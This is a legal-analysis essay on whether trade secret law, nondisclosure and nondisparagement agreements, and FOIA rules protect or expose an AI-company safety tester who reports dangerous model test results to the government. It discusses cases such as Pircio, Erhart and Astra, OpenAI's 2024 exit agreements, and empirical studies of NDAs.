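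The facts in *Christian* were unusually favourable to the employee. Christian had also allegedly disclosed documents to her husband, but in 2013, before the DTSA existed. Her only later disclosure was to her own lawyers, under a court order to produce evidence. Because she had already sued, the judge could see exactly which violations she was alleging. In *Unum*, Loftus was only considering legal action, and the judge found it unclear what violation he suspected.

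In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), an employee had complained of sex discrimination and then filed complaints with a state agency, using confidential information from her employer. When she learned that the company was investigating whether she had falsified her hours, she sent dozens of confidential documents to her personal email account, deleted information from her work account and photographed other material with her phone. The court refused to dismiss the case because it could not yet tell what her complaints to the agency had said, or whether she had made them in confidence. In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020), a court in Pennsylvania also refused dismissal, partly because the company's complaint did not show whether the employee had given the documents to his lawyer.

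The employee did much better in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the utility FirstEnergy comply with financial reporting law. In summer 2020, federal prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives with corruption, in a scandal that implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded FirstEnergy files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets. According to *SEC Whistleblower Files Retaliation Lawsuit Against FirstEnergy Corp* (Schweller, 2020), his disclosure led the SEC to open an investigation. Clearsulting and FirstEnergy sued Pircio, alleging that he had taken 57 files after Clearsulting dismissed him.

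Judge Philip Calabrese dismissed the trade secret claims before the two sides exchanged evidence. The companies argued that this exchange might reveal that Pircio had not acted "solely" to report wrongdoing. Calabrese called that speculation, since they had not alleged that Pircio showed the files to anyone except his lawyer and, through the lawyer, the government. On these facts, it did not matter whether his motives were entirely pure. This is a sensible reading of "solely", because many whistleblowers are angry with their employers and some hope for a reward, but these motives do not expose a secret to a competitor.

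A whistleblower can still be liable for what else she does with the secret. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), a Utah case, the immunity covered disclosures to a lawyer and the Department of Justice about suspected health care fraud, but not the alleged use of the same information to attract patients and encourage malpractice suits. An engineer who reported her employer to a regulator and then used the employer's training methods at a rival would have immunity only for the report.

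Pircio was also lucky that the companies attached a letter from his lawyer to their complaint. The letter stated that he had shared the documents only with counsel and, through counsel, with government officials. Calabrese could therefore see from the companies' own papers that the immunity applied, a situation he called unusual. Another company might leave such a letter out.

Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* suggests that Loftus might have done better against that tactic if he had first filed a formal answer to the complaint, setting out his own account, and then asked for judgment. A judge may still let the case continue if the two accounts conflict on something important. All of these rulings came from federal trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other judges. An employee with a good lawyer and a clean record of what she disclosed has a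 fair chance, but no guarantee, of ending a trade secret case early.

### How she got the documents

The immunity protects disclosing a secret, but it does not excuse acts "otherwise prohibited by law", such as "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". The Senate committee stressed this limit in its report. Freedom to Tinker warned that the limit could defeat the immunity entirely, because an employer might restrict access to its information by contract and then accuse any whistleblower of breaking the restriction.

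Calabrese rejected a version of that argument. FirstEnergy and Clearsulting said they could still sue Pircio for acquiring the secrets improperly, because he had opened files he did not need for his work. The judge replied that exceeding one's permissions was not among the "improper means" that the DTSA lists, such as theft, bribery and espionage. He thought the companies' theory was potentially nonsensical, because a whistleblower could be immune for giving a document to the government but liable for having obtained it.

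This helps employees against trade secret claims, but companies can bring other claims over the same documents. In *Unum*, the order to return the documents rested on conversion, which means wrongfully taking or keeping someone else's property. Loftus had conceded that Unum had at least a plausible conversion claim. In *Bodor*, the company could also proceed with a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, according to Troutman Pepper's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*.

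The hacking claim failed in Pircio's case because the appeals court that covers Ohio does not apply that law to people who misuse access they already have. A few months later, the Supreme Court adopted a similarly narrow reading for the whole country in *Van Buren v. United States*. A safety tester who copies test results that she can open as part of her job is therefore much less exposed to a hacking claim than one who borrows a colleague's password to reach the model's design files. A tester who describes the problem from memory may also avoid the conversion claim, since she has taken no documents.

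### The biological-weapon case

The tester has no immunity because she suspects no violation of law. She would meet nearly all the other conditions, since she is an individual, she would write to an official in confidence, and her only purpose is to warn the government. Immunity does not depend on whether the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the company. If her report includes the detail of the model's design, the company can sue her for disclosing it, even if the model could help someone kill thousands of people.

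The result is odd compared with what the rule does protect. Another employee would be immune if she had to reveal a trade secret to explain to an official how the company has been underpaying its contractors in breach of employment law. Yet the company's interest in the secret is no weaker in her case, and the danger to the public is far smaller.

Suppose the company had told investors that its tests found the model gave no significant help with biological weapons. The tester, who knows this is false, may suspect securities fraud, and she could give the SEC the test results and the design detail that explains them. She would not need to be certain that the company had broken the law. The model is just as dangerous as before, but the false statement gives her a suspected violation to report.

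Every new legal duty on AI developers, including one imposed by a state, can therefore widen the federal immunity without any change to the DTSA. Before SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents took effect in January 2026, an employee who revealed an unreported incident might have had no violation to point to. Now she can report the company's silence as a suspected violation, and federal law can shield her from a trade secret claim if she must reveal a secret to do so. The immunity could shrink again if the state repealed the duty or Congress overrode the state law.

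How much a new duty helps depends on what it requires. If a developer must only publish a report before releasing a model, the violation is a missing or false report. An employee could disclose facts showing that the report was false. But if the report was merely two days late and she revealed the model's design, the company could argue that she did not need to do so to report the delay, and that reporting it was not her real purpose. The statute does not expressly limit her to necessary information, and CLS Blue Sky Blog describes the demand that whistleblowers disclose only "relevant" information as one of the problems Congress meant to remove. Still, the less a secret has to do with the violation, the harder it is to believe that she disclosed it solely to report the violation.

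A duty not to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk to the public would let the tester report much more. The danger itself would then be evidence of a violation, so the tester could report the scores, the prompts and the design detail together.

Until such a duty exists, a lawyer may be the safest person for her to tell first. The immunity covers disclosures to an attorney for "investigating" a suspected violation, so if she suspects that her employer has misled someone, she can show the lawyer what she knows and ask whether the company broke the law. The immunity would probably still cover that conversation if the lawyer concluded that it hadn't. But if she then no longer suspected a violation, the immunity would not cover taking the same secret to a regulator.

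### Claims for breach of contract

The immunity protects against liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law". A claim that an employee broke her NDA arises under contract law, which the statute does not mention. The cost estimate in the Senate Judiciary Committee's report also describes the rule as preventing companies from seeking damages "under trade secret laws".

It is surprising that the immunity refers only to trade secret law, because the idea came from Menell, who objected that companies were using NDAs against whistleblowers. He wrote that his proposal would assure employees that they "do not violate their NDAs merely by consulting legal counsel" about a report to the government. He seems to have expected that removing trade secret liability would settle the contract question too. An employee could argue that Congress had the same aim and would not have protected her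 from a trade secret claim only to let the company sue for breach of contract over the same disclosure. The company would reply that Congress wrote "trade secret law" and that a court should apply those words as written.

The ruling in Pircio's case offers a partial solution. Clearsulting had sued him for breaking the confidentiality terms of his employment agreement, but the agreement incorporated section 1833(b). Calabrese therefore held that Clearsulting could not sue for breach of contract over any conduct that the section protected. He left open whether Pircio had broken the agreement in some other way, and he dismissed the remaining state-law claims but allowed the parties to bring them again in state court.

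The notice duty may have an effect that Congress did not spell out. Employers have to tell employees about the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, and many will do so by copying the statute into the contract. Under Calabrese's reasoning, a company that does this may have given up the right to sue over a protected disclosure. But another judge might read the copied words literally and conclude that the company had only acknowledged an immunity from trade secret claims. An employer that merely refers to a separate policy document has a better chance of keeping its right to sue, and if an employer gives no notice, the employee may have nothing in the contract to rely on.

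The gap matters most for information that is confidential but not a trade secret, as Freedom to Tinker also pointed out before the law passed. The tester's scores may well not be a trade secret, but her NDA very likely covers them. Even if she suspected a violation, the immunity covers only "the disclosure of a trade secret". Read literally, it could protect her for revealing how the model works but leave her open to a contract claim for revealing that it failed a safety test. A judge might well refuse to enforce the NDA in that situation, but would have to rely on general contract law or another statute.

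## Do nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements bind someone who warns the government?

An employer that cannot win under trade secret law may still sue for breach of contract, but US courts refuse to enforce some promises that would harm the public, including many promises not to report lawbreaking to the government. An employee who reports a suspected violation therefore has a good chance of defeating a suit over her NDA. The safety tester has a weaker case because the danger she wants to report is legal. Even a contract that no court would enforce can keep people quiet if they don't know it is unenforceable or can't afford to test it in court.

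### How a judge weighs the promise

Judges often use the test in section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Under that test, a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcing it "clearly" outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Judges look for public policy mainly in statutes, regulations and earlier court decisions, not in their own views of what would be good for the public.

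The US District Court for the Southern District of California used the test to decide part of *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc.* (2017). Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank, had promised not to disclose the bank's trade secrets or confidential information "in any manner whatsoever" unless his work required it or the bank agreed in writing. He came to believe that the bank had held back information the SEC had demanded, and he contacted both the SEC and the bank's main regulator. Later he sued the bank for retaliation. The New York Times reported the suit the next day, the share price of the bank's parent company fell 30%, and a few days later the bank sued him.

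The judge found that enforcing the agreement would respect freedom of contract and protect trade secrets, customers' private data and other confidential business information. She also cited an older ruling that employers who cannot rely on confidentiality will let their employees share less with one another, and so become less efficient. She weighed these interests against the policy of protecting whistleblowers, reflected in California's section 1102.5, several federal statutes and an SEC rule. She concluded that this policy clearly outweighed the bank's interests when it came to Erhart's reports to the two regulators, so the bank could not enforce the agreement against those reports.

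She considered each of Erhart's other actions separately. If he had given information to the press, which he denied, the whistleblower laws would not have protected him, according to *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2017). So an NDA that is unenforceable against a report to a regulator may still be enforceable against a leak to a journalist. This distinction fits the reasons for secrecy fairly well, since a newspaper's readers include competitors and foreign governments. Courts disagree about when a whistleblower may also take files.

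The ruling also shows the burden on the employee, who has to raise the defence and prove it. California courts have warned judges to void a contract only where the case is "free from doubt". The decision came more than a year after Erhart answered the bank's claims, and it did not end the case.

### The Astra settlements

The leading case on contracts that block cooperation with an agency is *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Astra USA, Inc.* (1996), from the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, was investigating three charges of sexual harassment at Astra. At least two of them alleged that the harassment affected a whole class of employees. In May 1996 a former employee told an investigator that she had relevant information but could not disclose it because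 of a confidential settlement with the company.

Astra had made at least eleven such settlements with people who said they had suffered or witnessed harassment. Each employee gave up her claims and promised not to discuss what had happened, file a charge with the EEOC, or help anyone else who filed one. The EEOC had contacted ninety employees, and only twenty-six had replied. The court noted that nobody had established why the others had not replied.

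The court weighed the harm to EEOC investigations against the harm to settlements. If victims and witnesses could not talk to the EEOC, its investigations would suffer badly, and even a few settlements that silenced them could defeat an inquiry into widespread harassment. Letting them talk would do little harm to settlements, because the employees would still have given up their own claims and Astra would not face new lawsuits from them. The court therefore held that a promise not to communicate with the EEOC is void. It reasoned that an employee's right to talk to the agency exists to protect the public, so her employer cannot buy it from her.

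Astra argued that the EEOC could use subpoenas, which are legal orders to give evidence, to get whatever it needed. An AI company might try the same argument. The court rejected the idea that employees should "speak only when spoken to", which would make investigations slower and more expensive. An agency also has to know there is something to ask about, which matters even more for AI because a regulator may not have heard of the test results it would need to demand.

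Astra also said it did not read its agreements as stopping anyone from communicating with the EEOC, though its lawyer had suggested at the hearing that employees must wait for a subpoena. The court replied that the company had written aggressive terms and could not escape an injunction by reinterpreting them once they were challenged.

The trial judge had also forbidden Astra to enforce the promises not to file charges, but the First Circuit reversed that part of the order because the EEOC already had three charges to investigate and did not urgently need more. The judges called the validity of those promises a close question and left it open. They pointed out that employers may be less willing to settle if employees can always file charges.

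### When the danger is legal

*Astra* gives the safety tester a good argument, but that case concerned sexual harassment at work, which Congress had prohibited and had assigned the EEOC to investigate. The court therefore easily found a public policy that the settlements would damage. By contrast, no law forbids the release of the tester's model, and no federal agency has a comparable duty to investigate it. Her employer would argue that a judge who let her break her promise would be inventing a policy that legislators had declined to adopt.

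Her lawyer could reply that legislators have shown concern about this kind of danger. SB 53, despite its gaps, treats catastrophic risk from AI as a public concern. Illinois protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, as does one of the federal banking statutes on which Erhart relied. A policy also need not come directly from a statute. In *Cariveau v. Halferty*, which the *Erhart* judge discussed at length, a California appeals court relied on a securities industry association's rules when it refused to enforce an investor's promise not to tell regulators about a securities agent's misconduct. The agent had returned the investor's money in exchange for that promise.

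But the association's rules served a federal securities statute, and the agent had broken them. The employer could also argue from the examples of Illinois and banking that legislators know how to protect reports of dangers that break no law, and that by protecting only some workers they may have meant to leave the others out. A New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (1992) decision quotes a legal treatise that calls the meaning of public policy "vague and variable", and a lawyer advising the tester before she made her report would probably agree.

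The balance might also differ for each part of the report. A judge could refuse to enforce the NDA for the test scores but enforce it for the design details, particularly if the scores alone would have been enough to warn the government.

The company could have trouble proving a loss, which a contract claim in California requires. If the agency keeps the report secret, no competitor gains anything from it. The company might lose money if the agency persuades it to delay the release, but suing over that loss would mean asking the tester to pay for the government's response to a real danger. A judge would probably dislike that claim, but the tester could still spend a great deal on lawyers before the judge ruled.

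### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-known dispute over such terms at an AI company never produced a court ruling. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement with broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms. The Institute for Law & AI explains that these terms would have stopped former employees from ever criticising the company, even if they used only public facts. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. At a fast-growing start-up, that stake can be worth more than everything else an employee owns.

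Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. In a comment on the web forum LessWrong, he estimated that the equity he was giving up would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He added that he was still not completely free to speak, because he had accepted a duty of confidentiality when he joined. Refusing the exit agreement preserved his right to criticise OpenAI but did not allow him to reveal what he had learned there.

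The news site Vox published the terms in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their nondisparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and said it would remove the terms from future exit papers. It did not release them from their confidentiality duties.

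Altman's statement that OpenAI had never carried out the threat is only a partial defence, because a threat can deter people without being carried out, and Kokotajlo had evidently believed this one. The threat also put former employees in a worse position than an ordinary NDA would have. The public-policy rule helps someone the company sues, but OpenAI could have cancelled the equity without suing, leaving the former employee to bring an expensive case to get it back.

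Some current and former employees, who had also published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI, had their lawyers write to the SEC. The letter went to the agency's chair at the time, Gary Gensler, and Senator Grassley's office obtained a copy. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, summarises its allegations about OpenAI's agreements:

- They made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
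- They required employees to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities.
- They required employees to keep violations confidential.
- They made employees give up the financial rewards that the government pays to some whistleblowers.

The second allegation is the most serious for safety reporting. An employee who must ask her employer's permission to warn the government loses most of the benefit of reporting confidentially, even if the employer always says yes.

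OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. A year after the terms became public, the SEC had announced no case against the company over them. The SEC may still have found something wrong, because it often closes investigations without announcing them. The publicity achieved more in a few days than the complaint visibly achieved in a year, but it required someone willing to risk a fortune and terms embarrassing enough to interest the press.

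### What a nondisparagement term protects

A nondisparagement term protects a company's reputation, and the reasons for protecting trade secrets do not support it. Someone who criticises the company using only published reports gives rivals and spies no new information. Of the interests that the judge in *Erhart* counted in the bank's favour, only freedom of contract would clearly apply to a promise not to disparage.

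That interest is sometimes legitimate. Two sides that settle a bitter dispute may both want the insults to stop, and a company may reasonably fear false accusations. But defamation law already gives the company a remedy for false statements of fact that damage its reputation. A nondisparagement term adds protection against opinions and true statements, which a regulator needs from an expert insider. The tester's view that the safeguards are inadequate may be more useful to an official than the scores.

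Whether a nondisparagement term covers a private report depends on its wording. Some terms apply only to public criticism. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) quotes a much broader one, in which the employee promises never to "make any statements, written or oral, that disparage" the company's reputation. A confidential letter to a regulator could break that promise. Under section 178, the company could show little interest in enforcing the term, so this ought to be the easiest kind for the tester to defeat, though she would still have to identify a public policy against enforcing it.

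### Making the attempt to silence people illegal

Like many statutes, the public-policy rule takes effect only when someone tries to enforce the contract. A company that puts an illegal gag clause in its NDA but never sues anyone will probably never have to defend the clause.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to enforce one, breaks the rule. The SEC can penalise the company without waiting for it to sue an employee. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that told witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations without permission. The SEC had no evidence that KBR had used the form to stop anyone from reporting.

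The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) that the SEC brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reports between the start of its whistleblower programme in 2011 and November 2024. It brought 11 of them in the 2024 fiscal year, more than in any earlier year. The largest penalty was $18 million. Over the whole period, the agency brought only five cases for retaliation against whistleblowers.

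The SEC used the rule again in January 2025, when the investment firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The case was mainly about the firm's failure to fix known weaknesses in its computer trading models, but the SEC also objected to exit agreements that required departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. An AI company might face a similar combination of a technical problem and a contract that discourages people from reporting it. In March 2026, GAO still listed the SEC as an agency that acts against restrictive agreements. But GAO's count of cases stops in November 2024, so it does not show whether the SEC kept up its record pace under new leadership.

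State laws have taken several other approaches. Sockin and his co-authors compare three that limited NDAs covering unlawful conduct at work:

| Law | What happens to the term | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Public-policy rule | A court may refuse to enforce it | Losing a suit that it chose to bring |
| Illinois, 2020 | Void if the employer imposed it and it bars truthful statements about unlawful employment practices | Mainly losing the suit |
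| New Jersey, 2019 | Unenforceable if it hides details of discrimination, retaliation or harassment claims | Paying the employee's legal fees as well |
| California, 2019 | Unlawful to demand as a condition of employment, or in exchange for a raise or bonus | A claim over the demand itself |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Unlawful to use it to impede reports of possible securities violations | A government penalty, even if it never sues |

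A company's lawyers will usually focus more on the last two rows. Suppose an overbroad NDA discourages ten employees from reporting something, and none of them challenges it in court. If the term is merely unenforceable, the company has kept all ten quiet without a penalty. If the term is illegal, any of the ten can send the agreement to the authorities, and the company may have to pay a penalty and rewrite its contracts. The penalty could be small for a large AI developer, though the embarrassment might still be significant.

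These rules would give the safety tester little protection. The three state laws concern unlawful conduct at work, and Rule 21F-17 protects reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, so it would help her only if her employer had misled investors about the test results. The AI whistleblower bills try to fill this gap partly with non-waiver clauses. These would use the first half of section 178, under which a judge does not weigh competing interests if legislation makes a term unenforceable.

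### Do unenforceable terms still silence people?

GAO interviewed officials at four federal agencies and representatives of six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most of the organisations said unclear or overly restrictive NDAs discourage people from reporting. They said that a court would probably not enforce a very broad agreement against a whistleblower, but that the employee may not know this. Some added that fear of a long legal fight stops people, and two mentioned the cost of asking a lawyer what an agreement allows.

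The report's most useful evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In 2023 its competition staff declared that contract terms impeding its investigations are unenforceable. But the FTC did not report taking action against such terms the way the SEC does. Its officials told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate, or had limited their cooperation, because of an NDA. Others had agreed to talk only after telling the company under investigation, as their contracts required, which gave the company time to prepare its answers.

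So people obeyed terms that the agency considered worthless. This is fairly direct evidence, though GAO did not count how often it happened. The six organisations were too few and too selectively chosen to represent employers or employees in general. Several exist to help whistleblowers, so they would be more likely to meet people whom an NDA had frightened than people who had ignored one. GAO also did not look at AI companies in particular.

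Sockin and colleagues tried to measure the effect with much more data. They used the three state laws as an experiment and looked at how reviews changed on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers anonymously. If NDAs had been suppressing complaints, reviews should have become more negative after the laws passed, especially in industries where many workers had signed one. In a survey of 33,000 workers, the share who had signed an NDA ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

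The three states had passed other measures against harassment at about the same time, so simply comparing them with other states could have been misleading. The economists therefore first compared, within each of the three states, how ratings changed in industries with many NDAs and in industries with few. They then compared that gap with the same gap in states that had not changed their laws. The first comparison removes the effect of any measure that affected every industry in a state equally, and the second removes national trends in particular industries.

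Across about 3.7 million reviews from 2015 to 2021, the laws lowered ratings by an estimated 0.27 stars in an industry where everybody had an NDA, compared with one where nobody did. On average, about 60% of workers had one, which implies a fall of 0.16 stars, or nearly 5% of the average rating of 3.5. The complaints section of reviews grew by about 8%, while the praise section did not. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22%. Workers who left poor reviews also became more willing to give their job titles, which suggests that they were less afraid.

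The team published the final version as *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2026). *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary by the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works, gives the final estimates, which are slightly larger. Ratings fell by about 6%, and mentions of harassment rose by 24%.

A report to a regulator is very different from a review on a public website, and the 2022 draft has weaker evidence on such reports. Sexual harassment charges at the EEOC rose by 26% after the laws took effect, but that comparison could not separate industries, and the 16% increase among women was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Inspections prompted by complaints to the federal workplace safety agency rose by an estimated 43%, which was also not statistically distinguishable from zero. The #MeToo movement and then the pandemic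 could explain part of both increases.

If the new laws caused even some of the increase in EEOC charges after 2019, that would suggest that many people had been obeying a restriction that did not bind them. Courts had been refusing to enforce promises not to talk to the EEOC since before *Astra*, more than twenty years earlier, so an NDA should already have had no effect on whether somebody helped the agency.

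Other recent work mostly supports the idea that NDAs hold back bad news. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found more news about companies, with a more negative tone, after states weakened NDAs covering misconduct. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that workplace safety improved after states limited NDAs. Employers may have fixed problems they could no longer hide. The safety finding is also evidence against the possibility that the news became more negative because workplaces got worse.

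Weakening NDAs may also do harm. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, found that start-ups hired about 8% fewer women after states weakened NDAs in harassment cases, and that the effect was concentrated among junior women. Some employers apparently avoided hiring the people they thought most likely to complain. An AI developer might respond to weaker NDAs by showing safety results to fewer employees, the loss of internal communication that the *Erhart* judge mentioned. Fewer people could then notice a danger or warn anyone about it. Nobody has measured whether AI companies would do this, and doing it would make their work slower and worse.

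All of these studies concern ordinary employers, and the state laws they examine were about misconduct. AI researchers are better paid and can more easily find another job, so they might be more willing to speak out than the average worker. But they have more equity to lose and work in a small industry where a reputation for disloyalty could follow them. Potential whistleblowers at OpenAI faced a far larger threat than most people face when they review their employer on Glassdoor.

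### Would clear exceptions solve the problem?

Employers can reasonably reply that if the problem is that employees misread their contracts, companies can add a sentence stating that nothing in the agreement prevents a report to the government. The NDAs would still bar disclosure to rivals and the press, and employees would know they could warn the government. California already requires a sentence of this kind about unlawful acts in certain agreements, and the federal workplace safety agency will not approve a settlement of a retaliation complaint if it restricts future reports to the government.

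The evidence partly supports this reply. When Sockin and his co-authors accounted for how much the local news had covered NDAs, the estimated effect of the laws on ratings shrank by 20%, and the effect on hidden job titles by 27%. People seem to speak more freely when they hear about their rights. A notice from the employer might work at least as well as a newspaper article, because it comes from the party that might otherwise sue.

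But much depends on the sentence's wording. Suppose the tester's NDA has a common exception: "Nothing in this agreement prohibits you from reporting possible violations of law to a government agency." Like the notice the DTSA requires, this sentence could discourage her from warning the government, because she has no violation to report.

An exception for contacting an agency also fails if another clause undermines it by requiring the employee to get the company's approval first or to tell the company afterwards. The FTC's experience shows why a duty to tell the company matters almost as much as a duty to get approval. A new template doesn't help people who signed the old one unless the company contacts them. The trial judge in *Astra* therefore ordered the company to send the injunction to every current and former employee who had signed a settlement, and OpenAI had to write to its former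 staff for the same reason.

A better exception could state that no agreement with the company prevents an employee from confidentially telling a government agency about a serious risk to public safety, whether or not the risk involves breaking the law. It could add that she does not need to ask the company's permission or inform it. This would remove most of the contract problem in the biological-weapon case. It might also help with trade secret law, because a company that had written this exception would have trouble denying that it had consented to the disclosure.

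The people GAO interviewed also described the fear of losing a job or not being hired by other companies, and no notice can remove that fear. The companies with the most to hide also have the least reason to adopt a broad exception voluntarily. A company that did adopt one could still protect its technology by naming the agencies that may receive a report and requiring a secure channel for the most sensitive details.

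## Does a trade secret survive being told to a regulator?

A trade secret usually survives a confidential report to a federal regulator. Competitors still don't know it, so it keeps its commercial value and its legal status, and an official who leaks it can go to prison. Makers of drugs and pesticides routinely give agencies their secrets to get products approved, and still treat them as secrets. The legal protection is weaker when an employee reports to Congress or to a state, and any agency can release a secret by mistake or be hacked despite the law.

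### The criminal ban on leaks

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021), known as section 1905 or the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the official also loses the job. The ban covers anything an official learns through official duties, so it applies to documents from a whistleblower as well as those the company filed.

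Section 1905 also protects information about a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", whether or not it is a trade secret. In the biological-weapon case, an official who leaked the design detail would very likely be committing a crime, and one who leaked the test scores might be too, because the scores arguably concern the company's operations.

According to *Protection Of Government Property*, part of an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, prosecutors must show that the official knew a law, a regulation or official agency policy forbade the disclosure. The manual also tells them not to use section 1905 against an official who released a record in a good-faith attempt to comply with a freedom-of-information request. An official's honest mistake could therefore destroy a trade secret without anyone going to prison.

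Prosecutions seem to be rare. Syracuse University's Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse lists two under this section of the U.S. Code in the 2026 fiscal year, though the count may not cover the whole year. It also doesn't show whether officials seldom leak company secrets or prosecutors seldom catch them. Even a rarely used criminal law probably worries civil servants who would lose their careers if convicted.

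The section may also not cover people who have left the government, because it applies to someone "being an officer or employee". An AI specialist at an agency might later take a job with a developer. If she then used a secret she had learned from a rival's safety tester, the rival could probably still sue her for misappropriation, because she had learned it under a duty of secrecy.

### Requests from the public

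Anyone, including a competitor, can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 of the act lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information" that came from a person. The second category is important because federal courts sometimes define trade secrets more narrowly under FOIA than state law does. Ropes & Gray's *Protecting Trade Secrets in FDA Submissions from FOIA Disclosure* (2025) contrasts the more basic definition in many state laws with the one a federal appeals court adopted in a case about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

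The leading case on what "confidential" means is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country had taken in food stamps each year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the sales figures. To withhold them under a test from 1974, the department had to show that publishing them would probably cause the shops substantial competitive harm. The trial judge found the evidence of harm speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The department decided not to appeal, so a grocers' trade group took over the case.

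The Supreme Court rejected the 1974 test because the act's text did not support it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. It held that commercial information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The shops met both conditions, so the Court did not decide whether the assurance was necessary. Wolff, McCarthy and Sterling (2021), in *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No “Assurance of Confidentiality” Required*, reported that several courts had since held it was not.

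This makes it easier to protect what a safety tester hands over, because an agency no longer has to predict how a rival would use a particular prompt or design detail. But under a separate 2016 rule, as Ropes & Gray describes it, the agency can withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. That harm should be easy to show for a design detail and harder to show for a one-line finding that the model failed a test.

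Exemption 4 only permits an agency to withhold a record, but section 1905 requires the agency to withhold it if it contains a trade secret and no other law authorises its release. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) explains that since *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), companies have been able to challenge an agency's decision to release a record in court, usually by arguing that the release would violate section 1905.

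These rules fit awkwardly with whistleblowing because they assume that the company sent in the information and knows the agency has it. Agencies have long asked companies for their views before releasing the companies' records. But if an agency asked a developer about an internal test log, the developer would learn that somebody had passed it on and might work out who. An agency that wants to protect both the secret and the source should refuse a request for the document without consulting the company, which it can do if the document is plainly confidential.

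### When the government chooses to publish

Congress can authorise an agency to publish trade secrets, and section 1905 then no longer applies. The Constitution limits this power by requiring the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it needed to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1978, Congress allowed the EPA to publish most such data and to use one company's data when judging a competitor's application. In many cases, the competitor first had to offer to pay for that use. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge blocked the new provisions as unconstitutional.

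The Supreme Court disagreed with the trial judge about most of the data. Whether publication amounted to a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed the data over:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Pesticide law made no promise about safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA would not publish data that both sides considered trade secrets | Yes, if Monsanto had marked them as trade secrets and received too little compensation |
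| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could publish most safety data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms and submitted the data anyway |

Section 1905 already existed in the earliest period, but the Court said it was "not a guarantee of confidentiality". Even for the middle period, the Court would not stop the EPA from publishing; Monsanto could instead seek compensation afterwards.

Unlike Monsanto after 1978, a developer whose employee has reported a secret has not knowingly traded its information for a licence to sell anything. If an agency published the design detail, the developer could argue that it had never accepted that risk, and the government could answer that it had made the developer no promise. *Monsanto* does not settle the argument, but a clear statutory promise of confidentiality would help the developer a great deal.

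The case gives a developer much less reason to object to the report itself. The Court was concerned with publication and with use for a competitor's benefit, and neither happens when an official reads a confidential report to decide whether a model is dangerous. If the secret did get out, though, compensation might come years later and would not make the information secret again.

### Congress, the states and outside experts

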